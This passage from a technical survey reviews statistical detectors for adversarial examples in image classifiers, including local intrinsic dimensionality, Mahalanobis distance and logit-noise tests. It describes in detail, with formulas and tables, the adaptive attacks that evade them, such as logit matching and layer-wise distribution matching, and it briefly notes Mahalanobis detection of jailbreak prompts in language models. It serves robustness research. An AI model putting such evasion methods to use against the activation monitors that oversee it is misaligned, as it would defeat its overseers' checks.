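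The check also assumes a claim that some of the papers didn't quite make. Most of them reported tests on a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as an approximation of the worst case. For Feinman and colleagues, the limit of 2.7 matches the average distortion of one of their attacks, not a maximum that they had defended against. Their measured detection rates can be accurate, but the check implies that, short of a breakthrough, those rates don't show protection against every change of the same size. Adaptive attacks had already shown this for several of the detectors.

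### The check with current classifiers

Classifiers have become more robust since 2021, so a claim must now be stronger to be surprising. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the highest reliable accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, which is 7.6 points above the best 2021 model trained without extra photographs. The network that holds this record comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Bunzel gives 75% for the most robust model, but that figure was measured with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, and an attack adapted to that model lowers it to 73.10%.

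In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) came close to the record by adding random noise to each image and then smoothing the image. Their network scored 74.32% on the standard attacks, but 73.00% when the attacks averaged over the randomness. So the record has hardly moved since 2024.

Most of the verdicts would stay the same. A classifier can't do better when the attacker can make larger changes, so no known classifier can exceed the 8/255 record of 73.71% at 10/255, where Lee and colleagues' detector implies 81%. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result implies 96% at 2/255, but no classifier on the leaderboard correctly labels more than 95.23% of images even when they are unaltered. Yin and colleagues' result implies 90% at an L2 distortion of 0.85, but the best known classifier reaches only 87.28%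 at 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% at 5/255 on ImageNet, where the record at 4/255 is 62.12%.

The narrower gaps may have closed. Ma and Liu's ImageNet result implies 68% accuracy at 1/255. A classifier that gets 62% right at 4/255 will do better at 1/255, quite possibly matching that figure. The seven-point gap for Feinman and colleagues and the two-point gap for Yu and colleagues could also have disappeared. Their claims would then be unsurprising, but they could still be false, and Carlini and Wagner had already evaded the detector by Feinman and colleagues.

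*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection of inputs near the decision boundary with transduction, in which the defender sees the unlabelled test images, altered or not, before settling on a model. It reports 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The reduction doesn't strictly apply to a model that changes with its test images, but as a rough comparison, 73.9% is below the 79% that an ordinary classifier had already reached at 4/255 by 2021, so the result would have passed this check even then.

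Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 will level off near 90%, and estimate a similar limit for people, because some altered images no longer match their original labels. A claim that a detector has robust accuracy well above 90% at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that outperforms people at 8/255.

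## Have layer statistics proposed since 2017 held up better?

Since 2017, researchers have used better statistics to look for signs of adversarial inputs in network layers. Several of the new detectors catch standard attacks far more often than the density and uncertainty scores of Feinman and colleagues did. But most have failed in much the same way as the older detectors when an attacker targets the statistic they use.

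### Counting the dimensions around an input

Density can miss how an input's neighbours are arranged. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma and colleagues drew an adversarial point and a natural one that have equally many neighbours nearby, at the same average distance, and therefore the same density. What differs is how quickly neighbours accumulate as one looks further out. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 2², and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2³, so the rate of growth gives the number of dimensions. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates this number around a single input x:

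LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) )⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour among natural images, measured in the activations of one layer, and the sum runs over the k nearest neighbours.

Suppose x lies on a surface and has four neighbours there, at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The estimate is 1.7. If an attack lifts x one unit straight off the surface, the distances become 1.03, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.41, and the estimate rises to 5.9. It rises because every neighbour is now at least one unit away, which brings the ratios between the distances closer to 1.

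Ma and colleagues computed the estimate at every layer, usually from the 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 natural images. They then trained a logistic regression to separate adversarial images from natural and noisy ones. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Density and dropout | LID | LID, trained only on fast gradient images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.704 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
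| Basic iterative, stopped at the boundary | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Basic iterative, run beyond it | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| Saliency map | 0.889 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

They also tried to evade the detector by adding the LID of the layer before softmax to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and every MNIST image when the detector used only that layer, and on every image in both datasets when it used all the layers.

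The all-layer result is weak evidence, because the attack lowered the statistic at one layer while the detector also used the others. The single-layer test is fairer, but the attack may have failed nearly every time because its search stalled. LID is hard to minimise, since the nearest neighbours can change from one step of the search to the next.

Ma and colleagues said their main goal was to describe adversarial regions, not to build a pure defence, and they left attacks with different confidence levels for later work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tried such attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, along with adversarial examples transferred from another network. They reported that LID had limitations in both cases and was ineffective on the transferred examples. An attacker could use either method without knowing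 that the detector exists.

### Distance in units of natural variation

Lee and colleagues based their detector, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, on the Mahalanobis distance. This is the ordinary distance after whitening, so it counts how many standard deviations an input lies from the average along each component. They assumed that the activations φ(x) of each class c follow a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is

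M(x) = max over c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

A very negative score means the input is far from every class. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and an input differs from the nearest class mean by 1 in each. The first difference contributes 0.25 and the second contributes 100, so the score is −100.25. The ordinary distance would count the two differences equally.

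The full method works as follows:

1. Average each filter's activations over all locations, which leaves one number per filter.
2. Nudge the input slightly in the direction that raises M. Lee and colleagues found that this helps to separate unusual inputs from natural ones.
3. Compute M at several layers.
4. Add up the scores with weights from a logistic regression trained on natural and adversarial images.

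They compared it with LID on a 34-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUCs.

| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | LID, trained only on fast gradient images | Mahalanobis, trained only on fast gradient images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Basic iterative | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

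The Mahalanobis detector performed best in every comparison here, and it was usually better at detecting attacks it had not been trained on. LID's AUC on Carlini-Wagner images was much lower than the 0.989 that Ma and colleagues had reported with a different network, so a statistic's AUC applies only to the network and attack on which it was measured.

The paper's introduction describes the 95.8% for Carlini-Wagner images as the share detected at a 5% false positive rate, but the results section gives it as an AUC. If it is an AUC, and the scores for clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 79% of these adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate and 55% at 1%. For attacks not designed to evade the detector, that is still a clear improvement on the 2017 detectors.

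### Combining layers and statistics

Different layer statistics detect partly different sets of adversarial images. In *Unity is strength* (2021), Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues combined LID and Mahalanobis distance with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around natural activations. The combination had the best AUC in 22 of 24 settings, with the largest gains on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images.

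The combined detector was less dependable on unfamiliar attacks. For one CIFAR-100 network, Craighero and colleagues trained every detector on fast gradient images and tested it on the basic iterative method. Mahalanobis distance alone had an AUC of 0.981, LID had 0.315, and the combination had 0.603. The regression had evidently given weight to LID, which tended to rate the new attack's images as less suspicious than clean ones. Craighero and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later work, but expected that fooling all the detectors at once would be difficult. Warren He and colleagues had found it fairly easy with an earlier set of three detectors.

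In *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing* (2020), Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a detector that is not trained on attacks. They reasoned that a picture of a cat altered to pass as a dog should look typical of cats and unusual for dogs. One of their statistics counts the classes of an input's nearest neighbours at each layer. If natural dog pictures nearly always have 18 or more dogs among their 20 nearest neighbours, a picture labelled "dog" that has 11 cats among its 20 gets a very low p-value. The detector combines the p-values from all the layers.

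This design is better for a defender who cannot list the attacks in advance. Raghuram and colleagues also wrote a custom attack against detectors that use nearest neighbours in the layers, and reported that their method matched or beat five others. Good results against an adaptive attack are better evidence than good results against standard attacks, but theirs also imply that the classifier is far more robust than any known, so the attack was probably too weak.

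### How the logits respond to noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, added random noise to an image and measured which way the logits moved. If the network labels x as y, then for every other class z and noise η they computed

g(x, η) = [Z_z(x + η) − Z_y(x + η)] − [Z_z(x) − Z_y(x)]

This is how much the score of class z rises relative to that of the predicted class when the noise is added. They averaged this gain over many draws of noise, standardised it using natural images, and flagged the input if the result for any class exceeded that class's threshold.

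Suppose an altered image of a cat has logits of 12 for "dog" and 8 for "cat", and that with noise they average 10 and 9.5. The network still classifies the image as a dog, but the gap between the two logits has shrunk by 3.5. If noise shrinks this gap by 0.5 on average for natural images of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the altered image is six standard deviations above the mean. The test can therefore work even when noise does not restore the correct label.

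Adversarial images respond this way because they stay close to their originals. For one attack on CIFAR-10, the distance from an adversarial image to its original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. Closeness to a decision boundary doesn't explain the effect, since the adversarial images were on average slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural images were.

The test detected 99.1% of adversarial images on the best CIFAR-10 network, with 0.2% false positives. On five ImageNet networks, it detected at least 99.6%, with at most 1.9% false positives. Roth and colleagues then attacked the test by averaging the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of each image, the method that had beaten the dropout detector. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the test still detected between 71% and 81% of the resulting images, with 3 to 5% false positives.

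This attack makes the wrong label survive noise, but it doesn't control how the logits shift. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, targeted the logits directly. For each class t, they averaged the logits of natural images that the network assigns to t, which gives a profile hₜ, and did the same with noise added, which gives h′ₜ. Their attack then minimises

0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − hₜ‖ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + η) − h′ₜ‖

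while changing no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. They tested it on a 56-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, against both the original test and a small neural network trained on the same logits. These are the detection rates at 5% false positives, for one of the noise levels they tried:

| Attack | Original test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
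| Copying natural logits | 2.2% | 1.6% |

The detection rate in the last row is below the false positive rate, so the detector flagged these adversarial images less often than natural ones. This is probably because the attack steers them toward the average natural profile, while natural images scatter around it.

Hosseini and colleagues then retrained the network on the new images. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attack also targeted the retrained detector. After 25 rounds of attacking and retraining, it caught 2.9%. They rightly ran the last attack after training had finished. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

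Hosseini and colleagues concluded that no statistic of the logits can detect adversarial examples. Their experiment, with one network and about 1,000 adversarial images per round, cannot establish a claim that broad. But it does show that the 99% detection rate came from something the attack had left uncontrolled, and that retraining the detector was not enough to fix this.

### Incomplete adaptive tests

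The gap between the two attacks on Roth and colleagues' test is typical. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented the test and twelve other defences, although all thirteen had come with attempts at adaptive attacks. By 2020, then, defenders had largely accepted that they should run such attacks, but the ones they ran were often incomplete.

Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This makes a detector's record hard to interpret, since a detector may be unbroken only because nobody has spent the time to design an attack against it.

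### Matching every layer at once

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, nonetheless looked for an attack that would work on many detectors without tailoring. They targeted the assumption that most layer-based detectors share, that natural and adversarial inputs have different distributions of activations. Their statistical indistinguishability attack alters a whole set of images together. If X is the set of altered images and G is a guide set of natural images with the labels that the attacker wants, it minimises

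γ · Σ MMDᵢ(G, X) + Σ L(xⱼ′, tⱼ)

MMDᵢ is the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets at layer i, and L is the classifier's loss for the target label tⱼ of image xⱼ′. γ sets how much weight the attack's objective gives to looking natural. The attack may change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale.

They first matched only the last hidden layer of a 50-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues' test, which relies on that layer, had needed at most 50 images to detect standard attacks every time. Given 100 of the new images, it detected them 1% of the time. Tests at layers up to about the 14th still detected the same images in at least 80% of trials. Matching the 5th layer instead cut detection at that layer to 3% but left it at 100% at the 14th.

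Matching one layer therefore leaves traces in others, apparently because two images that are close at one layer may be far apart at another. Distances between pictures of ships and pictures of horses at layer 2 had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those at layer 5, but only 0.16 with those at layer 14. This is also a problem for an attacker who copies the activations of a single guide image, as Sabour and colleagues did. Such images often evade detectors that test one image at a time, but when Kaya and colleagues tested them in batches of 100, for most layers the test detected them in over 60% of trials.

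Matching a distribution is more flexible, because an altered image can resemble different natural images at different layers. When the attack matched all the layers at once, 97% of the images still got their target labels, and no layer's test detected batches of 100 images in more than 3% of trials. The tests have a false positive rate of about 5%, so they did no better than chance. Raising γ to 128 made the images even harder to detect but cut the success rate to 58%.

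Kaya and colleagues also ran the attack on four detectors that test images one at a time. One of them, I-Defender by Zheng and Hong, describes each class's activations with a mixture of bell curves. The table shows what percentage of natural images each detector had to flag to catch 95% of adversarial ones, compared with 95% for random guessing.

| Detector | Standard attack | Indistinguishability attack |
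|---|---|---|
| Density, Feinman and colleagues | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| Logits under noise, Roth and colleagues | 56% | 88% |
| Layer p-values, Raghuram and colleagues | 83% | 90% |

The density score fell to chance level, but the others stayed slightly above it. The attack by Hosseini and colleagues weakened the noise test far more, so tailoring an attack to a detector is still worth the effort.

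The attack has weaknesses. With 2,000 adversarial images, half of them for tuning, Gao and colleagues' test detected it 78% of the time, so the two distributions are close but not identical. The attack also works best with full access to the network. When the researchers made the images on one ResNet and used them against another, only 46% succeeded, and testing the best layer detected batches of 100 in 84% of trials. An adversarially trained network was also harder to attack. At the usual limit, 42% of the images succeeded, and Gao and colleagues' test detected batches of 300 in 37% of trials.

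The same weakness affects data checks outside image recognition. Particle physicists routinely compare the distribution of each measured feature, and the correlations between pairs of features, in simulated and real collisions. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) altered simulated events while keeping both kinds of statistic almost unchanged, and changed the label that a network gave to 89% of events in a Higgs boson task. They constrained the changes across the dataset as a whole instead of keeping each event close to its original, so these are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. Still, agreement on the usual summary statistics is clearly weak evidence of how a network will respond.

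### Recent detectors and a retest

The Mahalanobis distance is still widely used, including on the activations of language models. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) applies it there to prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Other recent work, such as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), trains the detector against an attacker who knows it, much as Yin and colleagues did.

The master's thesis *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) retested LID and Mahalanobis distance alongside a new detector. The new detector uses ten small "student" networks trained to reproduce the features that a larger "teacher" network computes from natural images. The students have never seen altered images, so they should reproduce the teacher's features for those images badly. The detector flags inputs on which the students disagree with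 the teacher or with each other.

Against attackers unaware of the detector, Mahalanobis distance did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the new detector had a small lead on MNIST and SVHN. Rojas then gave the attacker full knowledge and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier and passed a detector with a 10% false positive rate:

| Dataset | LID and Mahalanobis | Student–teacher detector |
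|---|---|---|
| MNIST | attack failed | attack failed |
| SVHN | nearly always evaded | evaded about 20% of the time |
| CIFAR-10 | evaded at a very high rate | evaded at a very high rate |
| ImageNet | evaded at a very high rate | evaded at a very high rate |

The attack ran for only 20 steps, without restarts, and used a weighted sum of the two goals, which Bryniarski and colleagues had shown can waste much of the allowed distortion. Its failures on MNIST and SVHN may therefore reflect a weak attack. Its successes also need a caveat, because it could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 on a scale of 0 to 255, which can be visible. Even so, this fairly crude attack defeated every detector tested on varied photographs, seven years after the first of these statistics appeared.
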